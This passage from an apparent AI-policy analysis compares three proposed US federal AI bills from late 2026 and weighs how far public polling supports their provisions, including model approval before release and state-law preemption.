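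By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Beyond that they differ a good deal:

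- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

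None of the three is law, and none is likely to become law quickly. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but ABC News put them at 54 senators the morning after the election, short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump can also veto anything they pass. A bill would therefore need Republican support, and public opinion could matter most in winning it, since most Republican voters also put protecting the public first.

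### Has anyone used the polls?

No lawmaker or official appears to have cited the Fox poll as a reason for a bill, vote or executive order. The White House had drafted a version of the 2 June order before Fox published anything, so its timing, within a week of the results, does not show that the poll prompted it.

Campaigners use similar polls, and they often choose samples that will get a politician's attention. In February, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Ohio, Maine and Iowa, as well as voters in ten House districts (*New Polling*, 2026). It presented the results as evidence that battleground voters wanted AI guardrails. Such a poll is more useful to a nervous incumbent than a national one, though it doesn't measure how many of those voters would change their vote over AI.

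The Tech Oversight Project's May polls surveyed only the constituents of the two House members writing a preemption bill. One was Trahan, and most of her constituents opposed weakening state laws. Her FRONTIER Act, as revised by December, would leave stronger state laws in place.

This is the most suggestive case of a poll influencing a bill, but the only evidence is the order of events. In those seven months, company leaders had called for a slowdown and Democrats had won Congress. State officials had also been defending their laws since at least 2025. Any of these could explain the bill's position. Showing that polling mattered would require a statement from Trahan, an account from staff, or drafts that changed after the results arrived.

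### Is Congress ignoring a mandate?

Supporters of regulation can make a strong case that the issue's low salience is just an excuse for not passing binding rules. Other polls have found similar support to Fox's 80%, and majorities in both parties want safeguards, but the only general federal measures since May have been voluntary for companies. Hardly anyone names aircraft safety as the country's biggest issue either, but Congress would be wrong to conclude that voters don't want it to regulate airlines.

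The opposing argument is that voters agree on a goal but not on a law. The Fox poll didn't cover any specific rule, and all three bills would count as "protecting public interests". Polls on particular rules are a little more informative, but they leave out many of the choices legislators have to make. The table compares the main provisions with the closest poll results.

| Provision | Where it appears | Closest poll result |
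|---|---|---|
| Government can block dangerous models | All three bills | 80% would allow it once there is a known risk, but 49% would give the government the final say in a dispute (Verasight) |
| Regulator in the Commerce Department | All three bills | 80% favor a federal agency for AI (Program for Public Consultation) |
| Stronger state laws stay in force | All three bills | 50% want state rules until Congress acts, and 20% want states to keep setting their own (AIPI) |
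| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | 65% prefer required government review to a voluntary system (AIPI) |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI Act | At least 77% want companies to slow down or stop (Quinnipiac) |

These results support the MONITOR Act's compulsory approval over the voluntary system of 2026. They don't show that voters would prefer it to the SAFE AI Act, because no pollster in the table compared the two. On state laws, the bills go further than most of AIPI's respondents asked, since only 20% clearly wanted states to keep setting their own rules after Congress acted. Legislators can't learn from a question about slowing down how to measure an AI model's capabilities or who should set the limit.

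The second argument is right about the choice between bills, but it doesn't support passing none of them. A legislator who votes against all three can reasonably say that voters never asked for these particular rules, but would find it much harder to say that voters were content with voluntary rules. Judging by November, the legislator can still expect few people to base their vote on the issue.
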